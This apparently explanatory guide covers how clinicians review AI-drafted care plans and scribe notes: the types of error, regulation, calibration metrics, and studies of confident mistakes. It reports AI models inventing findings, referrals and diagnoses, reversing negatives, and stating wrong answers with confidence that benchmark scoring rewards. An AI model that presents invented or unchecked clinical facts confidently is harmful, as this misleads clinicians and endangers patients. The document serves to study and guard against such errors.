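# How to appraise an AI-generated clinical care plan: common errors and confident mistakes

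## What an AI-drafted care plan is and what reviewing it means

A care plan lists the tests, drugs, procedures, advice and follow-up a patient should receive next. Until recently clinicians wrote these plans, but increasingly a large language model (LLM) produces the first version. An LLM is a program trained on text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its plan is a draft until a clinician has checked and accepted it.

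Two other documents usually come before the plan, and an LLM may have drafted those too. The visit note records what the patient reported and what the clinician found. It often comes from an AI scribe, software that drafts the note from an audio recording of the consultation. The differential lists the diagnoses that could explain the problem, in order of likelihood or danger. A clinician may get one from a chatbot, by typing in a summary of the case, or from a tool that reads the patient's chart. Care plans also come from all three kinds of tool.

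The draft's source record is the material the software worked from, which may be the recorded conversation, the chart or typed text. Typed text contains the least information. If a doctor types a question about a patient's nosebleeds and forgets to mention the blood thinner, the model can't take it into account, and the plan may be sensible only for a patient who isn't taking one.

### From conversation to plan

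NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes products that record speech, sometimes add information from the health record, and convert it into a transcript. They then summarise the transcript, often to a template, and can attach clinical codes, draft referral letters, fill in parts of the record and suggest actions such as a referral. Any errors in the summary carry over into a differential diagnosis or care plan based on it.

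One hazard NHS England lists is a scribe mistaking a patient's hypothetical statement for a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose a woman with frequent migraines remarks that her sister once wondered whether her winter cough was asthma. The transcript records her words exactly, but the note reads "past medical history: asthma". When she comes back a month later short of breath, asthma goes to the top of the differential. Meanwhile, the plan for her migraines leaves out propranolol, a common preventive drug, because it is a non-selective beta-blocker, which people with asthma should not take. Avoiding propranolol is right for a patient who does have asthma, and the US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives a warning against this combination of drug and condition as an example of what useful software does.

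So every step after the note is sound reasoning from a false fact, and a reviewer who compares the plan with the note will find that they agree. The reviewer can find the mistake only by checking the note against the conversation. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* permits organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless they are needed to monitor the tool. The person who signs may well therefore be the last one able to check the summary against what was said.

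### How the software writes

An LLM writes by calculating how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given all the text so far, then picking one, adding it and repeating the process. Because the model was trained on enormous amounts of text, the probable continuation is often correct. But it produces "for 5 days" by the same calculation whether or not the source record or a guideline supports that duration.

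With retrieval, the software first searches guidelines or papers and passes the results to the model along with the question. The answer can then draw on a current recommendation as well as on what the model learned in training. The model still generates the answer word by word, and it can misinterpret a retrieved passage or fail to use it.

The main difference between a general chatbot and a clinical tool is that the clinical tool is built around searches of medical sources and has standing instructions about what a medical answer should contain. This seems to help. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2026) compared 20 LLMs with four clinical retrieval tools on 100 cases, rebuilt from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and on 1,000 variants of those cases. In automated tests, the clinical tools (tested in May and June 2026) made the fewest potentially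 severe errors. Their answers also got worse by less when physicians changed details that should have made no difference.

Two findings complicate a buyer's choice. A prompt that encouraged complete answers improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse. Wu and colleagues think this is probably because the tools already carry similar instructions. Also, when testers entered a subset of the cases by hand, as a clinician would, the products scored lower than in automated testing wherever both scores existed. The two rounds took place on different dates, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a published score may overstate how well a product performs for a clinician.

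A published error rate may also come from a different model. Wu and colleagues observe that experts cannot review models by hand as fast as new ones are released, and most published tests concern models older than the ones clinicians now use. The physicians in their randomised study worked with GPT-5.4, the strongest model they had when prompted for completeness, and newer models have appeared since. An old error rate is therefore weak evidence of the current rate, though the kinds of error probably change more slowly.

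### The four questions of a review

Reviewing a draft means asking four things about it, and each calls for a different comparison.

*Is the draft faithful to the source record?* To check this, the reviewer needs the recording, chart or typed text, and only enough medical knowledge to read it. A statement with no support in the source record is a fabrication, which many papers call a hallucination. A fact the draft changed, such as "moderate" pain turned into "severe", is an alteration.

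To judge whether the plan is medically right, the reviewer compares it with guidelines, drug labels and their own training. A note can be faithful to its source and still lead to a bad plan.

*Is anything missing?* Omissions are hard to check for because they leave nothing on the page. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one to a reader who trusts it. The reviewer therefore needs some idea of what the plan should contain.

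*Does it suit this patient?* A treatment that is correct for the disease can still be wrong for the patient because of poor kidney function, other medications, pregnancy, or what the patient is willing and able to do.

A draft can pass one question and fail others, as in the simplified example Wu and colleagues use, an uncomplicated urinary infection. Suppose the draft proposes a urine test and five days of the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. If it also mentions a fever that the patient never reported, it fails the first question. It passes the second because nitrofurantoin is a standard first choice. It fails the third because it doesn't say when she should come back if things get worse. If her chart shows badly reduced kidney function, the draft also fails the fourth, because nitrofurantoin is a poor choice for her even though the prescription matches textbook advice.

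Reviewers and researchers also distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission. An error of omission leaves out a fact or action that the plan should include, such as the missing advice on when to return. An error of commission states something false or recommends something that should not be done, such as prescribing opioids for the pain of that same infection.

Errors also differ in severity, which is how much harm the patient could suffer if someone followed the draft as written. Leaving out a reminder to drink enough water is a mild omission, while leaving out same-day hospital assessment for a patient with a urinary infection, a high fever and new confusion is a severe one.

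Wu and colleagues turned these ideas into a scale. Three physicians rated each possible action from 1 to 9 for whether its benefit outweighs its harm. Leaving out an action with a score of 7 or more counts as an omission, and recommending one with a score of 3 or less counts as a commission. Actions from 4 to 6 are uncertain and carry no penalty. The distance from the midpoint sets the severity:

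| Expert score | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | leaving the action out | severe |
| 8 | leaving the action out | moderate |
| 7 | leaving the action out | mild |
| 3 | recommending the action | mild |
| 2 | recommending the action | moderate |
| 1 | recommending the action | severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise it drops a tier. The raters were mostly specialists used to academic hospitals, and they judged only medical harm, not cost. They rated potential harm, since no patient received these plans.

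The FDA also uses "commission" and "omission" to describe errors by the clinician reading a draft. A clinician makes an error of commission by following bad advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Both kinds of omission occur when a draft leaves out needed care and the clinician therefore doesn't provide it.

### How many clinicians use such drafts

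The best recent figures come from the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), for which the American Medical Association questioned 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. Of these, 72% had brought at least one AI use into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline that more than 80% use AI professionally is generous, because the underlying 81% includes the 9% of respondents who were unsure which AI uses their practice offered.

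Fewer physicians, 30%, used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. Twenty-eight per cent used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17% for help with diagnosis. The AMA grouped care plans with discharge instructions and progress notes, so the survey doesn't show how many physicians let an LLM draft the plan itself. The figures are also self-reported and almost a year old, and use has been climbing quickly.

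### Who answers for a signed draft

NHS England holds the user of an AI scribe "responsible and accountable" for what goes into the record, and expects them to check every note within a time that allows a meaningful review. It repeated the substance of this in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter it sent to hospital leaders on 29 July jointly with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of medical devices. A hospital trust that employs the user owes its patients a duty of care that it cannot delegate, so a negligence claim may fall on the trust if no one else is found liable. NHS England acknowledges that there is little relevant case law.

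Clinicians may not get enough time for a meaningful review. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at the US health company Kaiser Permanente, told HealthDay (2026) that he and his colleagues end up correcting their scribe's notes. He worries that managers will count on the promised time savings and book more patients.

The United States has no comparable settled answer on liability. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, describes two documents from 29 October. In one, an issue brief, the American Medical Association warns that physicians could be blamed for AI systems they had no real ability to oversee. The other is Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act, which addresses liability by proposing a public meeting on how to divide it among clinicians, hospitals, developers and others.

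In the US, whether decision-support software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a health professional can review its recommendations. The software is exempt if it meets four criteria. First, it must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. Second, it must work with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines. Third, its purpose must be to support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Fourth, it must let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance, the current version of which is dated 29 January 2026. In the agency's view, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review.

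The FDA has loosened its guidance on software that gives a single specific answer instead of a list of options. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (FDA Law Blog, 2026) explains that the 2022 version treated such software as a device. The agency now says it will not enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, for a clinician to review, revise and finalise. If the same software also analyses brain scans, it is subject to full oversight.

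According to NHS England, Britain's MHRA decided in July 2026 that some AI scribes are not medical devices, provided their only purpose is to transcribe and summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to support diagnosis or treatment.

The Royal College of Physicians objected that AI scribes interpret and prioritise what they record, as well as transcribing it. Critics in BMJ Group's *AI scribes* complained that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The objection has force, because one misread remark can affect a prescription. Users can also easily make a scribe produce output beyond its intended purpose by accident. NHS England cautions that a free-text instruction can do this, and asks suppliers for safeguards against prompts for a diagnosis.

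American scribes face even less scrutiny before they reach the clinic. Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the hospital group MedStar Health, told HealthDay in May 2026 that no federal safeguard vets them. The FDA has since published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to anything. The risks the discussion paper covers include fabrications that look entirely credible. Patients, care providers and manufacturers had sent in hundreds of comments by the time the comment period closed on 19 October, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*.

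## Why confident wording does not show that an answer is right

An LLM writes its wrong statements in the same assured prose as its right ones. People use "confidence" to mean this assured tone, the chatbot's answer when a clinician asks how sure it is, or the signs of uncertainty that developers can look for in the calculation behind the text. Using one word for all three is confusing because they often don't match.

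### Tone, stated confidence and internal confidence

Tone is the choice of wording, such as "this is cellulitis" or "this may be cellulitis". Stated confidence is a number the model gives when asked, such as 90%. Internal confidence comes from the calculation that produces the text, and researchers estimate it in two ways. They can read the probability the model assigned to its answer, which is easiest on a multiple-choice question because the answer is a single letter. They can also ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back.

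A model can also answer a multiple-choice question in a confident tone when it gives that answer a probability below 50%. Suppose it assigns 45% to option C and splits the rest among A, B and D. C is still the most probable option, so the model writes "The answer is C" and gives reasons for C, without showing the reader the 45%.

Tone also depends on instructions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 correctly answered a physics question by saying that two carts that collide and stick together then have the same velocity. It was then asked to explain its answer. When instructed to mention that it was sure, it gave a sensible explanation. When instructed to mention that it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. If an instruction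 can add a spurious doubt to a right answer, an instruction to be decisive can presumably remove a justified doubt just as easily.

A stated confidence such as "90%" is more like tone than it appears, because the model produces the number by predicting text, as it does the rest of its answer. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, caution that such a figure may partly reflect real uncertainty and partly the prompt's request for a number.

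### Where the assurance comes from

Some of the confident wording comes from the training material. Textbooks, guidelines and specialists' letters mostly state what to do, and a model trained to predict such text learns to reproduce their tone as well as their content. A textbook author uses that tone after checking the facts, but the model can produce it for any sentence, whether or not anyone has checked it.

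*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; three of the four work at OpenAI) traces overconfident errors to two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate on an easier task, sorting valid statements from plausible false ones. A model that would often fail at the sorting will therefore also write false statements.

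Facts that follow no pattern are the hardest to sort into true and false, and Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as an example. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they predict that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Medicine has similar facts, such as the dose adjustment for a rarely used drug, though they did not study these. Spelling and grammar do follow patterns, and models rarely get them wrong, so clumsy wording won't reveal an invented dose in a draft care plan.

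In the second stage, developers refine the model and judge the results largely by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Under this scoring, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave some.

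Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose telling the model in advance how sure it must be to answer, and penalising wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. When *t* is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it scores better by abstaining. The journal version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), again attributes hallucinations to both next-word prediction and tests that count only accuracy.

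Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). A confident answer can therefore get a higher rating than an admission of ignorance. There is some evidence from GPT-4 that later training can make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. In an OpenAI chart that Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and matched it less closely afterwards. This evidence comes from one old model, and nobody has worked out how much each cause contributes to the confident wording of a medical draft.

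### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. In symbols, for every level of confidence *p*:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Real models miss this target, and the usual measure of how far is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bands of confidence, commonly ten of equal width. Within each band they take the difference between the share of answers that were right and the average confidence. They then average those differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

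$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here *n* is the number of answers and *n*ₘ the number in band *m*.

The most dangerous answers are those that are both wrong and confident. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, count these with what they call the unsafe confident error rate (UCER):

$$\text{UCER} = \frac{\text{wrong answers with confidence of at least } \tau}{n}$$

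The threshold τ is a matter of choice, and where they state theirs it is 80%.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It gives ten answers 95% confidence and gets eight of them right, then gives the other ten 65% confidence and gets seven right. The ECE is ½ × |0.80 − 0.95| + ½ × |0.70 − 0.65| = 0.10, so the confidence is off by ten percentage points on average. Two answers are wrong despite a confidence above 80%, so the UCER, which is a share of all answers, is 2/20, or 10%. Those two answers make up 40% of the five errors.

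A model can have a good ECE even if its confidence doesn't help a reviewer find its mistakes. If the model had given all 20 answers 75% confidence and got 15 right, its ECE would be zero, but a reviewer could not tell from the confidence which five were wrong. To find them, the reviewer needs confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 20 answers in the example have an AUROC of about 0.57.

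### Which kind of confidence contains information

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, compared the confidence that models stated with the probability they assigned to their chosen answer letter. In May and June 2024, they tested nine models on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. The models got between 57% and 89% right, but typically stated a confidence of 90 to 100 whatever their accuracy. In an extreme case, GPT-3.5 stated a confidence above 98 for 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones.

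The letter's probability was much more informative than stated confidence in every model. For GPT-4o, the strongest of the nine, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.87 for the probability. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time when the probability was above its best cut-off and 66% of the time when it was below. These models are old, but the experiment shows that a model's calculation can contain signs of uncertainty that its stated confidence leaves out.

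Clinicians can seldom use those signs. Chat products normally don't show probabilities, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not obtain them for GPT-5 even as researchers. A care plan also has no single answer letter whose probability could be checked, as a multiple-choice question does. The probability of the words "for 5 days" would reflect uncertainty about both the duration and the phrasing, since the model could have written "a five-day course" instead.

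An AI model can give the same wrong answer each time it is asked, so agreement between repeated answers can be falsely reassuring. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, inside a system that searches medical texts when the answers differ. All eight answers agreed at the first attempt on 746 licensing-exam questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

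Repetition exposes random slips, but a misconception that the model absorbed from its training text will come back each time. Wang and colleagues then challenged the unanimous answers with evidence for the alternatives. Wrong answers changed more often than right ones (in 14% to 27% of cases, against 3% to 6%), but most of the wrong ones did not change. Stronger models may well share fewer misconceptions. Even so, a clinician who regenerates a plan and gets the same one learns little about whether it is right.

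### Confident errors on 500 exam questions

Tahermazandarani and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of an older model with a newer one on medical questions. In an August 2026 paper, they gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for an answer and a confidence level for each. GPT-5 was only modestly more accurate than GPT-4o (82.8% against 78.4%), but far fewer of its errors were confident (about 17 of 86, against about 90 of 108).

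| Model | Errors in 500 questions | Confident errors | Abstentions in 500 once the right option was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 17 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 108 | 90 | 191 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 147 | 124 | 184 |
| Mistral-7B | 251 | 249 | 119 |

Part of GPT-5's advantage comes from its lower stated confidence, which averaged 81% against GPT-4o's 91%. Many of its right answers probably fell below the 80% threshold too. A reviewer who rechecked everything below the threshold would catch most of GPT-5's errors but would also recheck many correct answers.

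Tahermazandarani and colleagues also gave the models the same 500 questions with three kinds of warning attached. The mildest warned that some clinical details might be incomplete. The next warned of ambiguous or partly missing information, and the strongest warned that the information might be insufficient and instructed the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. Accuracy and average confidence hardly changed. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.9% with no warning and 89.5% with the strongest. The researchers conclude that the models fail to take in signals of uncertainty.

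That seems a little harsh, because the questions had not changed, and a model that stuck to a well-founded answer did nothing wrong. The strongest warning also reduced confident errors, the kind that matter most, from 90 to 65 for GPT-4o and from 124 to 81 for GPT-4o-mini.

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which counted as the only acceptable choice. GPT-4o chose it 38.2% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 36.8%, Mistral-7B 23.8% and GPT-5 19.2%. (The paper's figures for the fifth model, LLaMA-3, contradict each other.) GPT-5 had made the fewest confident errors in the first experiment, but it was the least likely of these four to abstain in the second. Its average confidence fell to 69%, however, and 93 of its 404 wrong choices were confident, compared with 214 of GPT-4o's 309.

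The low abstention rates may partly reflect the test's design. The correct answer was missing from the list, but the questions still contained all the information needed to work it out, so "insufficient information" was also false. A model that had worked out the answer therefore had only false options to choose from. Picking the nearest one is a poor but understandable response, and a strong model might do it more often than a weak one.

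### When a key fact is missing

Care plans more often go wrong because the question is incomplete, as when a doctor asks about a patient's nosebleeds without mentioning that the patient takes a blood thinner. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) created incomplete questions by having GPT-4.1-mini remove the most informative fact from each of about 2,000 exam-style questions. Some versions also included an option to abstain.

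Human annotators then reviewed a sample of 49 rewritten questions and judged that in 38 of them a clinician should have declined to answer, asked for more information or ordered tests. The Qwen models checked against these judgements abstained in only 5 of the 38. They also abstained in 2 cases where an answer was reasonable, so most of their abstentions were justified. The sample is small and stronger models exist, but missing 33 of 38 cases leaves a lot of room for improvement.

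Across the wider set of models, deleting the crucial fact raised measured uncertainty less than adding an option to abstain did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, slightly *reduced* abstention. The instructions may partly explain these results, since they told the models that one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort.

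Ordinary requests for a care plan also encourage an AI to answer when it lacks information. "Draft a management plan for this patient" asks for a plan and does not invite the reply "I would need to know her kidney function first". A complete-looking plan is therefore no evidence that the typed summary contained enough information to support one.

### Are newer models better calibrated?

The best models' stated confidence probably matches how often they are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the squared distance between stated confidence and outcome, known as the Brier score, where lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one 0.01. Someone who guessed among four options and stated 25% confidence each time would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini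 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Opus 4.6's stated confidence was, if anything, too low.

Five of the 15 models, however, did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then one of Google's newest models. Within a generation, the larger model did better, and GPT-5 did better when it used more than minimal reasoning. A clinical product built on a small, cheap model may therefore be badly calibrated even if the model is new. None of the questions were medical; they were about things like a marble in an upturned mug or the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*.

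Reasoning also improved calibration in Michael, BenShushan and colleagues' *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested 11 somewhat older models on six sets of general questions. In one set, the models estimated a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gave the chance that the estimate was within a certain margin. Reasoning models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 on this set, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

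Over all six sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also found in research on people. When they had to guess the age at death to within a year, they put their chances at 34% but were right less than 10% of the time. If the pattern holds in medicine, a chatbot's stated confidence is least reliable on difficult cases, which are the ones clinicians are most likely to ask it about.

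*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) is the medical study most favourable to stated confidence. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, read 45 invented case descriptions, each in three prompt formats, and chose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive impairment due to depression. Where the evidence favoured one diagnosis, it was right 93.5% of the time but its stated confidence averaged 78%, so it was underconfident. Its confidence fell when information was missing, and the AUROC was 0.876. In the cases designed to be undecidable, it always answered that more information was needed. The prompt had asked directly whether more was needed, which may explain much of the contrast with the Qwen models, which did not report this.

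However, when the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer's and some signs pointed to depression, the model was right in four of nine trials, yet its stated confidence was 73%. The nine trials used only three case descriptions, so the success rate is an unreliable estimate. But memory loss with low mood is not unusual in older patients, and the good overall average would not have revealed the problem.

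A model's accuracy does not show how well calibrated it is, meaning how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports on two versions of the Llama model that answered 95.7% and 95.0% of questions about patient records correctly but had calibration errors of 0.123 and 0.039. Calibration can also vary with the patient. In *Calibrated?* (2026), stating that the patient was homosexual made GPT-5.1 less accurate on open-ended medical questions and made its Brier score 5.3% worse.

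### From exam questions to care plans

Almost all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, but a care plan is free text. Removing the options makes the task harder. In *ROUNDS* (2026), seven models averaged 76.9% on medical questions with answer options and 57.0% when they had to name the diagnosis without them. On one set of skin cases, the average fell from 79.7% to 44.3%. On another set, GPT-5-mini answered every question correctly with options and 84.8% correctly without them.

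Exam results are a fair guide to which model to prefer, but they don't reliably show how often its plans will be wrong. In *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), 23 models answered questions about hospital discharge summaries, and their accuracy with answer options correlated at 0.948 with their accuracy in free text, where 1 would be a perfect match. This correlation concerns the order of the models, so the one that does best with options will probably do best without them, but all of them may still score lower in free text. The type of question also matters, because the answer to a question about a discharge summary is usually in the summary, whereas a model has to produce a diagnosis itself.

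Byun and colleagues tested eight open models on questions about medical images and found that all eight were overconfident, more so on open-ended questions than on closed ones such as yes-or-no questions. Among the mid-sized models, the calibration error of stated confidence averaged 0.243 on closed questions and 0.419 on open-ended ones. The largest Qwen model was more accurate than the smallest but just as overconfident. These were fairly small models reading scans, so the figures won't transfer to a leading model writing a care plan, though the gap between closed and open-ended questions plausibly will.

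Developers can correct the confidence figures afterwards. Byun and colleagues fitted a simple adjustment to answers whose correctness they already knew, and the 0.419 fell to 0.042. The adjustment lowers inflated figures without changing their order, so a confident wrong answer still ranks above a hesitant right one. It also needs answers already marked right or wrong, and care plans are hard to mark that way. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) points out that answers in real clinical settings are often partly correct, which makes calibration fundamentally harder than in an exam.

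A single confidence percentage for a whole plan is hard to interpret. If a model's output includes "95% confident", the figure could apply to a typical action or to the entire plan. If a plan contains ten actions, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% (0.95^10). The amount of checking needed therefore differs greatly depending on what the figure refers to.

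Better calibration also cannot reveal omissions, because confidence applies only to what the plan contains. A plan may leave out an essential action even when 95% confidence is justified for every line in it.

### How readers respond to wording

Readers use an answer's wording to judge whether it is right. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 US adults questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The questions were either exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, or trivia questions answered by a GPT-4o model. With the models' normal explanations, participants tended to overestimate accuracy on the exam questions. They were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so the explanations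 left out most of the models' information about which answers to doubt.

In a second experiment, the team varied the wording and length of the explanations. "I am not sure" lowered trust and "I am sure" raised it. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, but the extra length did not help them spot wrong answers. A draft plan with a paragraph of rationale under each item may gain undeserved trust in the same way.

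The researchers then simulated what would happen if the model's tone matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the responses in which it did. Participants became better at judging which answers were right, but their own exam answers did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to replace an answer they doubted. They had gone along with the model in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

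Clinicians reviewing a plan in their own field know far more than these participants did and can judge a recommendation by its clinical content. But a general practitioner reading a plan for a rare metabolic disease may have little to go on except the wording.

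## Notes and summaries that depart from the record

Wording is a poor guide to accuracy, so a reviewer has to compare a draft with its source record to check whether it is faithful. Researchers have done this for thousands of sentences in visit notes and chart summaries. They have mostly found more missing facts than invented ones, though an invented fact is more likely to be dangerous.

An error can enter at three steps. A scribe first transcribes speech and may get a word wrong. An LLM then selects what to keep and may drop something important. When it rewrites that material, it may change or add a fact. Software that summarises a chart skips the transcription. Outsiders seldom know which step failed. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) explain that they could describe the errors but not trace their causes, because commercial scribes are closed products.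 Most explanations of a particular error are therefore inferences from how the software works.

### Invented findings and referrals

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on 100 emergency visits to a San Francisco hospital. The models summarised the emergency doctor's note, with an instruction to add nothing to it. GPT-4 still wrote that one patient would have follow-up with rheumatology and neurology, which the note didn't mention. Reviewers described 48 fabrications in GPT-4's summaries, including 11 of specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged and seven of advice on when to return to the emergency department.

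Discharge summaries usually end with follow-up and advice on when to return, so a model that predicts likely text tends to supply both, whether or not the doctor gave them. An invented referral can do harm by reassuring the patient's own doctor, who may assume that a neurologist will soon see the patient.

Scribes invent findings too. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a purchasing test in which scribe vendors produced notes from the same two simulated consultations. Nine of the 20 vendors that the province later approved had submitted notes containing fabrications. Some notes recorded "no masses found", although nobody on the recording had discussed masses. Others added blood tests or a referral for therapy. The next clinician would take "no masses found" to mean that someone had felt for a lump and found none. The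 software probably produced the phrase because it is common in the examination section of notes.

Models also fill gaps in the source with guesses. The San Francisco hospital had removed identifying details from its notes, and the redaction sometimes hid clinical information. In 15 cases GPT-4 replaced the missing words with a guess, such as "headache". In one, it changed a migraine to vertigo "likely due to a stroke", which received the highest harm score of any GPT-4 error in the study, 6 out of 7. Charts in everyday use aren't redacted this way, so the 15 cases inflate the study's fabrication count. However, a model could fill in a chart's unfinished sentences or a recording's inaudible passages in the same way.

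A scribe may also add a diagnosis. Between August 2024 and January 2025, Draper and colleagues played eight consultations performed by actors to seven commercial scribes. In a consultation about prostate symptoms, four of the seven added a diagnosis that the clinician had not made, typically benign prostatic hyperplasia, a non-cancerous enlargement of the prostate. This error is easy to overlook because the diagnosis is a sensible guess for such symptoms. But a later reader who takes it for the clinician's own conclusion may see less reason to check for cancer.

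### Reversed negatives and changed severity

Some alterations reverse a finding. One of GPT-4's emergency summaries reported a positive HINTS examination when the doctor's note gave the result as negative. HINTS is a bedside test of eye movements that helps distinguish a stroke from an inner-ear problem in a dizzy patient. Another summary reported a pelvic scan as normal when it was not.

Reversals were also common in the largest of these manual studies. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found 191 sentences in GPT-4's notes that the consultation did not support. Of these, 56 negated a clinically relevant fact. Most of the reversals were in the plan, where they contradicted what the clinician or patient had said.

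Negatives are easy to lose because they often depend on one short sound. A patient asked about an antibiotic allergy may answer "mm-hm" or "uh-uh", and the answer is lost if speech recognition drops or confuses the sound. Even a perfect transcript can be hard to interpret, as with the reply "no, no, no, no, yes" in Draper and colleagues' recordings. Rewriting adds another risk, because a model condensing "no fever, chills or cough, but some chest pain" must apply the "no" to the first three symptoms but not to the chest pain.

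*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports a summary that changed the severity of a patient's heart condition. In August and September 2024, ten physicians in San Diego tried a summary tool that Epic had built into its record system using the original March 2023 version of GPT-4. One physician noticed that a cardiology note described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the heart's outflow valve, as severe, while the summary described it as moderate. (The article's discussion reverses the two words.) The difference matters because severe stenosis with symptoms is usually a reason to replace the valve, whereas doctors usually just monitor moderate stenosis.

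The physician added that the clinic note had reviewed earlier heart scans. The model may have taken "moderate" from one of those, though Kahl and colleagues don't establish this. A long chart can contain several grades of the same disease, each correct when it was written. If a summary includes an outdated grade, it is wrong even though the reviewer can find that grade in the chart.

### Plans recorded as events

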